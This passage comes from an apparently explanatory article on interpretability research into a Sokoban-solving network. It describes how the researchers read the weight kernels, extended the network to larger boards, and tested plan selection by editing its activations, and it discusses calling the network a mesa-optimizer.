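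The analysis also uses the network's pixel input. The first two layers have no nonlinearity, so the researchers could multiply those layers' weights with those of the next step to get a single kernel that maps red, green and blue values to a channel. The kernel shows how a plan starts next to boxes and targets, but interpreting it requires knowing that brown pixels are boxes and red pixels are targets. As with the image filters, that convention comes from outside the weights.

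The kernels helped explain a failure on boards larger than those used in training, where activity in the path channels faded before a long path was complete. The original network solved a zigzag puzzle only up to 15 × 15 squares, but after the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the channels by 1.2, it solved versions up to 25 × 25.

They also concluded that the network prefers whichever plan it completes first. The network lost 0.1 points for each move during training, so one would expect it to value short paths, and it does usually take them. But the path channels don't seem to represent length. A plan grows by one square at a time, so a short path is normally complete first, and the competition between plans then removes the others.

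To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers built a puzzle with one path of 13 squares and another of 7, and set the network's stored activations so that both plans were two squares from completion. The network chose the longer path. When the longer plan was three squares from completion and the shorter plan was two squares away, it chose the shorter path.

Both explanations predict short paths on normal puzzles, so testing the network on more of them would have done little to distinguish the two. Reading the weights helped because the kernels suggested where the explanations would disagree. But the deciding evidence was again the network's behavior, this time after a change to its internal state on a single puzzle.

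Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence that it plans internally is strong, but the description of its goal is less complete. The researchers can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why slightly changing an obstacle sometimes makes it choose a different plan.
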